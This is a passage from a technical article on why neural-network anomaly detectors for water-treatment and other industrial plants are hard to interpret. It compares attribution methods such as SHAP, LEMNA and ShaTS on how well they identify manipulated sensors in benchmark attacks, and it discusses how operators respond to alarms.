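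Some cells have a physical meaning, so "weights without meaning" is too strong a description. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) compared the memory cells of an LSTM that forecasts river flow with the state of the catchment and found some that correlated fairly strongly with snow or soil moisture. *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology* (2020) found something similar in a network that had received no information about snowpack or soil water. But the researchers already knew which quantities to look for and had a record of each to compare with the cells. Finding a cell that follows the snowpack also doesn't explain how the network uses it, and the remaining cells are still uninterpreted.

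In the tank rule, an extra cubic metre an hour of inflow always adds 0.192 mm, but in an LSTM the effect of one reading depends on the others. Suppose a gate has the value σ(6*v* − 6*p* − 3), where *v* is 1 when the valve is open and *p* is 1 when the pump is running. Opening the valve raises the gate from 0.05 to 0.95 when the pump is off, but only from about 0 to 0.05 when the pump is on. The weight on the valve is 6 in both cases, so knowing it isn't enough to predict what opening the valve will do. This gate has two inputs and is still readable, but a gate in the first layer of the SWaT network has 115 inputs (51 readings and 64 hidden values).

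The forecast also depends on readings that are no longer on the screen. The detectors that Fung and colleagues trained use the last 50 time steps of SWaT's 51 channels, or 2,550 numbers, so an operator who compares an alarm with the plant's current state sees only one fiftieth of the input. Two moments with identical current readings can get different scores because a pump stopped 40 seconds earlier in one of them.

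### Why the error is a poor reason

Most detectors can at least list the channels with the largest errors. An error shows that a reading was unexpected, and by how much, but not why. If the level in a tank rises less than forecast, the same error could come from a stuck sensor, a falsified reading, a leak in the tank, or a flow meter that overstates the inflow.

The error can also appear on the wrong channel. In the invented tank, the valve is open, the pump is off, and 40 litres a minute flow in, so the level rises by a third of a millimetre a second. An attacker freezes the reported level at 700 mm. The network forecasts one second ahead from the last 50 seconds of data. The real level in the table follows from the size of the tank, but the forecasts are made up as an illustration.

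| Time after the freeze | Real level | Reported level | Forecast level | Reported inflow | Forecast inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 700.3 mm | 700 mm | 700.3 mm | 40 l/min | 40 l/min |
| 25 seconds | 708 mm | 700 mm | 700.2 mm | 40 l/min | 34 l/min |
| 50 seconds | 717 mm | 700 mm | 700.1 mm | 40 l/min | 25 l/min |

After one second, the reported level is 0.3 mm below its forecast, which is too little to notice. The false reading then enters the window, and the network uses it to make the next forecast. The forecast error for the level therefore never reflects the growing gap between the tank's real level and the reported one.

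After 50 seconds, the window contains only readings of 700 mm. In the training data, the level stayed flat this long only when the valve was shut or the pump was removing water as fast as it arrived. The network therefore forecasts less inflow, and the true reading of 40 litres a minute looks wrong. If the level normally varies with a standard deviation of 100 mm and the inflow with one of 20 litres a minute, the error is 0.001 standard deviations on the falsified channel and 0.75 on the healthy one. An operator who trusts the list sends someone to check the inflow meter, the only instrument showing that water is still coming in.

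A real network's training determines how far its forecasts shift, and some networks would mostly repeat the last inflow reading. An autoencoder has the same weakness because it reconstructs every channel from a window that includes the false level.

### How errors spread between channels

Engineers call this the smearing effect, and it can occur without a neural network. Suppose the first of two channels normally moves twice as far as the second. Principal component analysis with a single direction describes this relationship exactly. If the first sensor then reads 1 too high while the second is correct, the method finds the closest point that fits the normal pattern, which is 0.8 above the true value for the first channel and 0.4 above it for the second. The errors are 0.2 on the faulty sensor and −0.4 on the healthy one, so the healthy sensor shows twice as large an error.

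In a linear method, engineers can calculate how an error spreads across channels and correct for it. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes a score that rescales each channel's error by a factor specific to that channel. When only one sensor is faulty, no healthy sensor can rank above it on this score, though one can on the plain error. An LSTM has no comparable guarantee because the way an error spreads changes with the readings.

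Haldimann, Guerriero and colleagues (2019), in *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs*, measured the effect in a recurrent network. They took recordings from eight sensors at a petrochemical plant and added a growing offset to one of them. A healthy sensor accounted for the largest share of the total error until the offset reached about 15% of the faulty sensor's average reading. With any smaller offset, an operator following the errors would have replaced the wrong sensor.

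Haldimann and colleagues then trained the network with a penalty for forecasts that vary together, and the offset needed to identify the faulty sensor fell to about 5%. The penalty also makes detection worse, because the network forecasts accurately by using the relationships between channels, and weakening them makes the errors noisier. They therefore suggest running two networks, one to detect faults and one to locate them. When they applied the penalty to the faulty sensor alone, the network identified it at every offset they tried, but this can make faults in other sensors harder to locate. These results come from one sensor in one plant, so the 15% is not a general figure. The conflict between detecting and locating is likely to be general, because anomalies like the falsified tank level show up only in the relationships between channels.

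The plant itself also spreads errors. In one SWaT attack, the attackers raised a conductivity reading to 16, and the controller responded by shutting down the reverse osmosis stage. Fung and colleagues found that a GRU detector's error on the false reading was too small to raise an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the shutdown had caused other channels to drift from their forecasts. Those channels' readings were accurate, and their errors reflected a real abnormality in the plant, but they pointed to the consequences of the attack rather than to the false reading.

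Newer designs have this problem too. *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization* (Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) describes how an anomaly in one channel spreads through a network's internal values into the reconstructions of other channels, and warns that ranking channels by error can hide the source. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, a joint project with Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a network that trains only on connections that physically exist in the plant. This should limit how far an error can spread, but it can't separate the level, valve and pump of a single tank, because they are physically connected.

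### Secrecy, training and size

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. A company may keep its algorithm secret. The people affected may lack the training to read code. The mathematics of machine learning, which adjusts very many quantities at once, may also not match the way people reason. Each source has a different remedy, so it matters which of them affects the operator.

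If a vendor keeps a detector's workings secret, a contract can require their disclosure. But even when Fung and colleagues assume that the plant can inspect every input, output and parameter of its detector, explanation methods often fail to rank the manipulated channel first. Training operators helps even less. A course on neural networks could teach them to follow the equations of an LSTM, but those equations are the same in a water works and a chemical plant, and what the network has learned about a particular plant is in its weights.

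The network's size is a more important reason. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. One forecast by the SWaT network from a 50-second window takes about 3.1 million multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 36 days.

But Lipton also argues that size can make any model unreadable, and that a long list of rules or a large linear model may be less transparent than a compact network. He therefore adds two other kinds of transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how training behaves, for example because it always arrives at the same solution. Researchers still use this scheme. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for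 instance, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. A detector for SWaT can be transparent in one of these three ways but not in another.

| Detector | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have a meaning? | Is its training predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 handwritten rules | No | Yes | No training needed |
| Principal component analysis, 30 directions | No, it has 1,530 weights | Sometimes | Yes |
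| Two-layer LSTM | No | Rarely | No |

The second column matters most to an operator. Nobody can hold 1,000 rules in mind, but an alarm usually involves only one or two of them, and the operator can read those. An LSTM, even one as small as Joshi and colleagues' 16-unit network, has no such part that the operator can read on its own.

### What an engineer can inspect

An engineer with full access to the network can do much more than read its weights. After an alarm, the engineer can run the same window through the network again with one sensor's readings changed. If replacing the frozen level with one that rises by a third of a millimetre a second brings the inflow forecast back to 40 litres a minute, the frozen level probably distorted the forecast. The engineer can also look for memory cells that follow a known quantity, or retrain the network without a suspect channel.

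All this takes time and requires a copy of the data separate from the running plant. The engineer must also guess which of 51 channels to change and what its true readings would have been. The result explains one alarm but doesn't give the operator a rule to apply to the next one. Meanwhile, the operator has the score, perhaps a list of errors, and the ordinary screens.

The engineer also has difficulty checking a network before it goes into service. Anyone can compare the tank rule with the tank, but the only way to check a network is to run it on examples. Wolsing and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to notice when a model has only fitted quirks in its training data. For example, the LSTM that learned to forecast "off" for SWaT's standby pump would pass every test on a recording in which that pump never runs.

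### Instruments that operators cannot derive

One objection is that operators don't need to understand their instruments. Few could derive the equations behind a magnetic flow meter, yet they routinely act on its readings. Lipton similarly points out that if trusting a model only means being confident that it performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. He also observes that human decisions are not transparent in any of his three senses, although people can give reasons afterwards.

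An operator has no use for 66,000 weights, and requiring a full understanding of the network would, by the same standard, rule out most equipment in the control room. A good track record can replace understanding, but these detectors don't have one, and where anomalies are rare, it would take years to collect enough true alarms to judge them by.

A flow meter also measures a physical quantity that a technician can check independently, with a second meter or by timing how long a tank takes to fill. If the results differ, one of them is wrong. An anomaly score doesn't correspond to any physical quantity in the plant, so an operator can check it only by finding the anomaly, which is the work the alarm was supposed to save.

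A model can also perform well on average while using a bad rule. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put them in danger. A doctor who could read the rule would reject it at once, but could not detect the problem from the test scores.

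Finally, an alarm, unlike a flow meter's reading, is useful only as the start of an investigation. Lipton compares a bare prediction to an adviser who suggests a conference for a student's paper without giving a reason, so the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. An operator may know that a contractor is working on the inlet valve today, but this helps only if the alarm has something to do with the valve. The operator therefore does not need to know how the network works, but does need some indication of what in the plant to check.

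### Networks that are almost linear

The other objection is more promising. If linear copies of several deep detectors work about as well as the originals, perhaps a readable model could replace the network. *Towards Interpretable Physical-Conceptual Catchment-Scale Hydrological Modeling using the Mass-Conserving-Perceptron* (2024) gives evidence from hydrology that some networks are more complicated than their task requires. Its river flow model, built from units that conserve water, had 20 parameters and performed nearly as well as the best LSTM, which had 223. An LSTM with three memory states, the same number as the readable model, had worse median performance.

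But that model covers a single river basin, and hydrologists already knew how water moves through one. A treatment plant also has control programs, chemical dosing and 51 channels. Even a linear model can be hard to read. One that forecasts all 51 channels from a 50-second window would have 51 × 2,550 = 130,050 weights, nearly twice as many as the LSTM has parameters. Lipton warns that individual weights in a linear model can also be misleading, because they may change sign when someone adds or removes a related input. SWaT has many related inputs, such as a valve and the flow through it.

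A transformer can also lack a readable rule, even though its form is nearly linear. Shimillas and colleagues prove that a transformer's internal values have much the same form as a classical statistical model, a weighted sum of readings from different channels and times. But the network recalculates the weights on past readings for every window, so the weights an operator learned for one alarm would not apply to the next.

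A copy also has to agree with the original network on the particular alarm the operator needs explained. The copies that Sarfraz and colleagues made mostly agreed with the originals, but that alarm may be one of the few on which copy and original differ. If the copy is reliable even there, the plant could run it instead of the network.

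## Can explanation methods show which sensor or actuator is at fault?

A plant that keeps its neural network can add software that estimates how much each channel contributed to an alarm. These estimates, called attributions, usually narrow the search, but they don't reliably rank the right channel first. In a test on three plants, the channel with the largest error was the manipulated one in only 24% to 39% of detected attacks, depending on the network. More elaborate methods did better only when the researchers supplied the attack's start time, which an operator doesn't know. Newer methods have better published results, but the tests differ too much to show which method is best.

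### Four ways to score a channel

The simplest attribution method ranks channels by the squared error each contributes to the anomaly score. The detector already calculates these errors, so they only have to be sorted. The method suits a detector with 51 outputs because each output belongs to a channel. However, a false reading can cause larger errors on healthy channels than on the channel that reported it.

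A saliency map measures how sensitive the anomaly score *s* is to each reading in the window. The version that Fung and colleagues use multiplies each reading by the gradient of the score, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that reading rose slightly:

*a*ᵢ = Σ *x*ᵢ(τ) · ∂*s*/∂*x*ᵢ(τ).

The sum is over the time steps τ in the window. Having many outputs is again not a problem, because the score already averages the squared errors of all channels.

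Suppose a toy detector forecasts a tank level as 0.9 times the last level plus 0.5 times the valve state, and its anomaly score is the squared error. If both inputs are 1, the forecast is 1.4. If the observed level is 0.9, the error is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. The score's gradient is 2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 for the last level and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the valve. If attribution is gradient times input, these are also the attributions, so the last level ranks first. But if an attacker closed the valve and the software coded "closed" as 0, the valve's attribution would be 0 whatever its gradient.

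SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. The players are the inputs, and the payout is the network's output. Let *v*(*S*) be the average output when the inputs in a set *S* keep their actual values and the software fills in the others from reference data. The attribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

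where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. In words, the formula adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when *i* joins, and averages over all possible orders.

In an invented example, the falsified tank has only two channels, the frozen level and the open valve, and the output is the anomaly score. The score is 0.02 with neither actual reading in place, 0.05 with only the level, 0.04 with only the valve, and 0.27 with both. The level's attribution is 0.13, the average of the 0.03 it adds alone and the 0.23 it adds once the valve reading is in place. The valve's is 0.12, the average of 0.02 and 0.22. Together they account for the full 0.25 rise in the score. This is a fair account of the detector, which reacted to the combination, but it hardly helps an operator who needs to know which reading is false.

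LEMNA (local explanation method using nonlinear approximation) was designed for security software. It makes many slightly altered copies of the window, runs them through the network, and fits a simpler model to the results. That model is a weighted mixture of linear ones:

*y* ≈ Σ πₖ (βₖ · *x*), with Σ |βₖ,ⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ *L* for each *k*.

Here *y* is the network's output, πₖ is the weight of the *k*th linear model, and βₖ holds that model's coefficients, which serve as attributions. The limit *L* keeps the coefficients of neighbouring inputs similar, a reasonable assumption for consecutive readings. LIME, an older method, fits a single linear model instead.

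The usual SHAP and LEMNA software explains one output at a time, but a detector has one output per channel. Fung and colleagues, like earlier researchers, explain only the output for the channel with the largest error. If the frozen level has distorted the inflow forecast, for example, SHAP could in principle trace that forecast back to the level. But the result depends on which channel has the largest error, and the other 50 outputs are left unexplained.

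### The test on 156 manipulations

Earlier evidence for attribution was limited. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that they could locate eight of ten SWaT attacks from a few of the largest errors, and Hwang and Lee tested SHAP on only two attacks. Fung and colleagues collected 43 manipulations from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. When an attack changed several channels, they counted each channel's change as a separate manipulation.

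They trained a CNN, a GRU and an LSTM for each plant, all with two layers of 64 units and a window of 50 time steps. They set the alarm threshold at the 99.95th percentile of the scores on normal validation data. They then ranked the channels by error at the first alarm during each attack.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Manipulated channel ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
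|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% |

These percentages are much better than chance, since a random list of ten would include a given SWaT channel only 20% of the time. But they leave out the manipulations the detector missed. The CNN both raised an alarm and ranked the right channel first in 40 of the 156 cases, or 26%. The test also leaves out false alarms, for which the software would produce an equally plausible ranked list.

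Two older statistical detectors, which model each channel separately, ranked the right channel first in only 8% and 18% of the manipulations they detected. Such detectors cannot account for the rest of the plant responding normally to a manipulation. Modeling how channels depend on each other, as the networks do, therefore seems to help locate the source.

To compare methods across plants of different sizes, Fung and colleagues divide the manipulated channel's rank by the number of channels and average the results. Lower is better, and a random order would give about 0.5. For the CNN, ranking by error gave 0.187, compared with 0.224 for SHAP, 0.246 for LEMNA and 0.257 for the saliency map. The more elaborate methods also did worse than ranking by error on the GRU and the LSTM.

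### SWaT attack 10 and the timing problem

The elaborate methods' results depend heavily on which 50 time steps they explain. In the attack with the falsified conductivity reading (attack 10 in Fung and colleagues' numbering), the GRU detector raised its alarm more than 100 seconds late, after the plant had shut down its reverse osmosis stage.

A window that ends at this alarm begins more than 50 seconds after the attack did. It misses the jump in the conductivity reading but includes the plant's reaction, so the attributions are likely to point to the reaction. A window that ends when the attack begins contains only normal readings. Fung and colleagues get the best results from a window that begins with the attack and ends 50 seconds later. It contains the false reading throughout and as little as possible of what followed.

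Few alarms come at such a favorable time. The table groups the CNN's alarms by timing and gives each method's average rank.

| Time from start of attack to alarm | Alarms | Error ranking | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 time steps | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50–99 time steps | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 time steps or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

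About half of the alarms came in the first 50 time steps of an attack, and all four methods did worst on these. This is partly because the saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA explain only the 50 readings used to make the forecast, not the latest reading. If the alarm comes in the first second of an attack, none of those 50 readings has been manipulated. Some early alarms may also be coincidences, since Fung and colleagues counted any score above the threshold during an attack as a detection.

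Attack 10 therefore shows a possible failure rather than a typical one. The saliency map and SHAP did perform worse when alarms came late, but the error ranking performed best then, perhaps because the errors had become large and persistent. A more common problem is that fast detection, which operators want, leaves little data for an explanation.

When Fung and colleagues supplied the true start of each attack and used the window after it, LEMNA became the best method on all three networks. For the CNN, its average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112, or from about 13th place to 6th among 51 channels. It did equally well on attacks that the CNN had missed (0.106), but the error ranking did far worse on them (0.334).

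This suggests that LEMNA could be useful after an incident, when an engineer can try several starting times in the historian's data. It is less useful during an alarm, because it needs a starting time and the detector's only estimate is the time of the alarm.

### On/off actuators and small manipulations

Even with the start supplied, the results depend on what the attacker changes. The average ranks for the CNN are below. A continuous actuator, such as a valve that can open halfway, can take intermediate positions.

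| Method | Sensors | Continuous actuators | On/off actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ranking | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

The saliency map, SHAP and LEMNA find continuous actuators very well but on/off actuators poorly. Fung and colleagues attribute this to the software treating an on/off state as an ordinary number. A gradient estimates the effect of opening a valve slightly, but the real valve only opens or shuts, and a network can respond very differently to a full switch. Small random changes to the input have the same flaw, because they produce valve states such as 0.97 that never occur in the plant.

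Every method also did worse on smaller manipulations. The manipulations in the real attacks ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations from the channel's mean. A reading 91 standard deviations from the mean would probably trip an ordinary limit alarm that identifies the channel, so an operator would hardly need an attribution. The falsified level of 700 mm is an ordinary reading, and attributions tend to be least accurate in such cases, where the operator most needs them.

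Attackers can make the task even harder. With the CNN, LEMNA's average rank was 0.070 for attacks on one channel and 0.252 for attacks on several. Fung and colleagues also simulated attacks that approached the same false value gradually instead of jumping to it. In the five cases where every detector caught both the sudden and the gradual version, the gradual change increased the LSTM's average time to raise an alarm from 174 to 1,090 seconds. LEMNA's average rank at the time of the alarm went from 0.072 to 0.634, which is worse than a random order. Five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the change is very large.

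Because the methods have different weaknesses, Fung and colleagues combined three of them. They rescale the attributions to make them comparable and calculate

error + saliency + LEMNA for a sensor, and

error + β · (saliency + LEMNA) for an actuator.

A β above 1 gives less weight to the error where it is least reliable. This combination beat each of its parts at most time steps, whether time was measured from the start of the attack or from the alarm. The best version used a β of 2.5 and readings from 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so it doesn't require knowing when the attack actually started.

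For the LSTM on SWaT, the combination left the manipulated channel out of the top ten in very roughly 20% of attacks, compared with 40% for the plain error ranking. That is a real improvement, although Fung and colleagues appear to have chosen β and the delay on the same attacks they scored. An operator would also have to wait about half a minute after the alarm for the best list.

### Newer methods and their tests

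*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) treats all of a channel's readings in the window as one player in the Shapley formula, so it replaces them together. Ordinary SHAP scores each reading separately, and the software adds up the scores for each channel afterwards. With 44 active channels, an exact calculation would still need 2⁴³ sets of channels, or about nine trillion, for each attribution, so ShaTS uses a sample of 880.

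ShaTS ranked a manipulated channel first in 14 of 21 detected SWaT attacks, compared with 6 for SHAP. It found the right stage of the plant in 19, compared with 8 for SHAP. Since both methods explained the same network, this is good evidence that grouping the readings helps.

The result from Franco de la Peña and colleagues is much weaker evidence about a plant's first attack. Their network was a classifier trained on labelled attacks, and they split every 1,000-second stretch of data between training and testing, so the training and test data could include parts of the same attack. They also averaged each channel's attribution over the whole labelled attack, whereas an operator responding to an alarm has data from only the start of an attack and no label.

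The next method tries to capture pairs of channels. Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, add noise to the window, as LEMNA does, but fit a factorization machine, a model that comes from recommendation systems:

*ŷ* = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ ⟨**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ⟩ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ.

The second sum runs over all pairs of channels. Each channel has a list of ten numbers, **v**ᵢ, and the product of two channels' lists gives the weight of that pair. This requires far fewer parameters than a separate weight for every pair. For the final ranking, the software adds each channel's own weight to its pair weights.

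The timing in this test is realistic because Avdalović and colleagues start at the alarm and average over the next 50 time steps. Across all detected SWaT attacks, the factorization machine ranked the right channel first only 7% of the time and SHAP only 6%, compared with about 2% for a random choice. For attacks on several channels, the factorization machine reached 25% and SHAP 10%, but the LSTM had detected only eight such attacks, so one or two cases could explain the difference. On single-channel attacks in WADI, SHAP reached 71% and the factorization machine 56%. The team removed false alarms before scoring.

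A third approach changes the replacement values. When SHAP removes a reading, it usually fills the gap from reference data without regard to the rest of the window, which can create impossible states such as a full flow through a closed valve. The network may react to the impossible state instead of the missing reading. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, write the difference as follows, where *f* is the anomaly score, *W* is the window, *W*₋ᵢ is the window without channel *i*, and *W*′ᵢ is the replacement:

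marginal: E[*f*(*W*) − *f*(*W*₋ᵢ, *W*′ᵢ)], with *W*′ᵢ drawn from *p*(*W*ᵢ)

conditional: E[*f*(*W*) − *f*(*W*₋ᵢ, *W*′ᵢ)], with *W*′ᵢ drawn from *p*(*W*ᵢ | *W*₋ᵢ).

The conditional version takes its replacements from normal periods when the other channels had readings similar to their current ones. A second network compresses each window to a few numbers, which the software uses to find the three most similar normal windows.

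This method should work for the tank with the falsified level reading. To test the level, the software looks for normal windows with an open valve, a stopped pump and an inflow of 40 litres a minute. The level rises in all of them, so substituting a rising level removes the anomaly, and the level gets a high attribution. To test the valve, the software looks for normal windows with the same inflow. The valve is open in those too, so the replacement changes nothing. The method works here because the accurate channels outnumber the false one. An attacker who also falsified the inflow and valve state could reverse the result.

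On SWaT, the new method's top three channels included an average of 54% of the manipulated ones, compared with 39% for ShaTS and 6% for SHAP. Choosing three of the 51 channels at random would also average 6%, so SHAP did no better than guessing. The new method's top three included none of the manipulated channels in 14 of the 36 attacks, and all of them in most of the others. Four of the 14 are attacks that no detector could be expected to find (4, 13, 14 and 29), but the other ten are failures of the explanation.

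Mishra and colleagues scored windows labeled as anomalous, so their test doesn't depend on when an alarm comes. One explanation took about 22 seconds, which is acceptable for an operator but too slow to update every second. They also applied the method to a blast furnace with more than 100 sensors, and report that process engineers confirmed the explanations in nearly all the cases they reviewed. This result is encouraging but hard to judge without the number of cases, and one member of the team works for the furnace company.

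The highest figure comes from a causal model. Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, use normal and attack data to learn a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, then fit an equation to each channel. The attribution of a channel is

E[*s* | do(*x*ᵢ = anomalous value)] − E[*s* | do(*x*ᵢ = normal value)].

The term "do" means that the software sets the channel to that value in the model and computes the effects along the arrows. The arrows are meant to show which channel drives another, which correlation alone doesn't show. Homaei and colleagues report that the method ranked the right channel first 78% of the time across SWaT, WADI and HAI, compared with 45% for SHAP. For stealthy attacks on SWaT, it did so 68% of the time.

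There are reasons to doubt that figure. About 9% of the SWaT arrows that the team could check contradicted known physics. Control loops are also hard to represent in such a graph, because the valve physically changes the level and the level changes the valve through the PLC. In its example, the paper describes SWaT's attack 1 as a manipulation of the level sensor in the first tank and counts the model's answer, that sensor, as correct. But Franco de la Peña and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues both list the inlet valve as the target, so by their labels the model's answer would be wrong.

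### The same method with different scores

All four of these papers test SHAP as a baseline, which gives a rough idea of how much the tests themselves differ.

| Test | Measure | SHAP | New method | Readings explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franco de la Peña and colleagues, SWaT | A manipulated channel ranked first | 29% | 67% | The whole labelled attack |
| Avdalović and colleagues, SWaT | Manipulated channel ranked first | 6% | 7% | 50 time steps from the alarm |
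| Mishra and colleagues, SWaT | Manipulated channels found in the top three | 6% | 54% | Windows labelled as anomalous |
| Homaei and colleagues, three testbeds | Right channel ranked first | 45% | 78% | Readings when the score is above the threshold |

SHAP's success rate ranges from 6% to 45%, a wider gap than most of the improvements over SHAP that the papers report. The 6%, in the third row, is low even though SHAP only had to place the faulty sensor or actuator in the top three. The new methods' scores therefore can't be ranked against each other. The comparison with SHAP within each paper is fairer, but a baseline that does no better than guessing may have been set up badly.

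The data differ as well. Mishra and colleagues list 49,500 time steps for SWaT, about a twentieth of the full recording, so they must have thinned it out or used only part of it. The attack numbering also differs, since the attack on two chemical sensors that Avdalović and colleagues call number 27 is number 38 for Mishra and colleagues.

The conductivity attack that Fung and colleagues call number 10 appears to be number 19 in both the ShaTS test and the conditional test. ShaTS gave the conductivity sensor 92% of the total attribution, averaged over the attack. The better of the two conditional versions did not rank that sensor in its top three. But this doesn't show that ShaTS is the better method, because its classifier was trained on labelled attacks, while the detector in the conditional test was trained only on normal data.

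A fair comparison would use one detector, trained without attack labels, and explain its alarms at the moment they occur. Of the four newer tests, Avdalović and colleagues' comes closest to this and has by far the lowest scores on SWaT.

### Faithful to the model, or right about the plant?

An attribution can fail by misrepresenting what the network did. It can also fail when it represents the network correctly, if the network reacted to something other than the cause of the anomaly. Researchers can test for the first kind of failure without knowing anything about the plant, because it concerns only the software.

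Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, in *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process*, measure faithfulness by replacing random sets of readings with baseline values and recording how far the anomaly score falls. Their measure is the correlation

corr( Σ *a*ᵢ , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ₛ) ),

where the sum runs over the replaced readings and *x*ₛ is the altered input. If the attributions are faithful, replacing readings with large attributions should lower the score a lot. Jakubowski and colleagues also measure stability, which is whether similar inputs get similar explanations, and compactness, which is whether a few readings account for most of the attribution. On a simulated steel mill, SHAP did best overall on these measures.

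Faithfulness, stability and compactness can all be measured without knowing the true cause of an anomaly, so an explanation could score well on all three and still lead a technician to the wrong part of the mill.

In a separate experiment, Fung and colleagues tested faithfulness alone. They took a window of normal data and used the network's forecast as the "observed" reading, so every error was zero. They then shifted one channel in the window by two standard deviations, which made that channel the only possible source of error. For the CNN on SWaT, the shifted channel had an average rank of 2.6 with the saliency map and SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with the error ranking.

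For real alarms, the order was reversed, and the error ranking did best. The error ranking is a poor guide to how the network uses its inputs, but it includes the latest reading, where a new manipulation first appears. The saliency map and SHAP describe the network better, but during an attack the network may be reacting to several disturbed channels at once. A more faithful explanation is therefore unlikely to be enough for the operator to identify the faulty sensor or actuator.

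One ShaTS result is likely a faithful explanation that points to the wrong equipment. The attack manipulated the main pump of the first stage and a level sensor in the third, but ShaTS gave 88% of the attribution to the standby pump. That pump doesn't run in SWaT's normal recording, so a classifier trained on labelled attacks could easily learn that a running standby pump means an attack. If so, the attribution describes the classifier correctly, but a technician who inspects the standby pump will find that it works.

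Ranking the channels can't identify the cause of an anomaly when no channel measures it. Three of the four kinds of anomaly in the simulated steel mill are higher roll friction, a less efficient bearing and a less efficient motor. The 42 variables include forces, torques, speeds and currents, but not friction or efficiency. The crew could use a good attribution to find the right pair of rolls, but they would still have to work out that the bearing was worn.

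The test attacks largely avoid this difficulty because the attackers recorded which channels they changed. Accuracy on SWaT therefore measures how well a method finds a falsified signal or a hijacked valve, and may be a poor guide to how well it finds a leak or a blocked pipe. Even for a falsified signal, the attribution is only a suggestion about where to look. In the tank with the frozen level reading, operators need an independent measurement of the water's depth to establish that the level sensor is wrong.

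## What do operators do with an alarm, and what do they ask of it?

After an alarm, the operator checks it against other readings, looks for the cause, sends someone to the equipment if necessary, decides what to do and records what happened. An unexplained anomaly score can start this work but helps little with the rest. When researchers ask people in industry what they want, the answers include help finding the cause, fewer false alarms and a human in charge of the response. But most of those people were security staff or engineers, and the studies that showed explanations to plant operators were small.

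### From the alarm to the repair

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues describe this work at a coal-fired power plant in Boxberg, Germany, owned by the company LEAG. Four or five operators run a 900-megawatt unit in shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and they call a shift good if little happens. They find anomalies by following the alarm and message logs and watching trends, which are graphs of readings over time. Many anomalies come from changes in coal quality, and others from start-ups and shutdowns.

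When an alarm sounds, an operator usually acknowledges it first, so that colleagues know someone is dealing with it, and then checks whether other readings agree. This check is slow at Boxberg because the screens don't show a sensor's configured limits next to its readings. The operator has to look up the limits in the control software, compare them with the trend by hand, and then search for any related alarms.

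Operators often cannot find the cause of an alarm from the control room alone. Field operators discuss the anomaly with their colleagues at the screens, then go out to inspect the equipment and fix it. One of them pointed out that a machine may be making strange noises that nobody in the control room can hear. The field operators keep a log book of repairs, and the control room operators check their shift books when an incident is similar to an earlier one.

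The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, describes a similar division of labour. Operators respond to alarms and pass a problem to technicians when it needs more expertise. They can also ask machine coordinators, who know which machines are undergoing maintenance. At SWaT, a colleague who knew about the maintenance could have immediately explained why a storage tank was emptying with no recorded outflow.

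Plants seldom automate recovery from safety alarms because the possible causes vary so much, according to *Managing the unexpected* (2025). The operator therefore has to choose the response, often after hours of having little to do while the automatic controls ran the plant.

### What a bare score leaves out

Engineers who follow ISA-18.2, an industry standard for managing alarms, evaluate each alarm's purpose, priority and required response in advance, according to Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts*. For a high-level alarm on a tank, the purpose might be to prevent an overflow and the response to close the inlet valve.

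Nobody can write such an entry for an anomaly score, because the score can rise for hundreds of reasons that call for different responses. A runbook, which gives written instructions for known problems, doesn't help either, because the operator has to identify the problem before looking it up.

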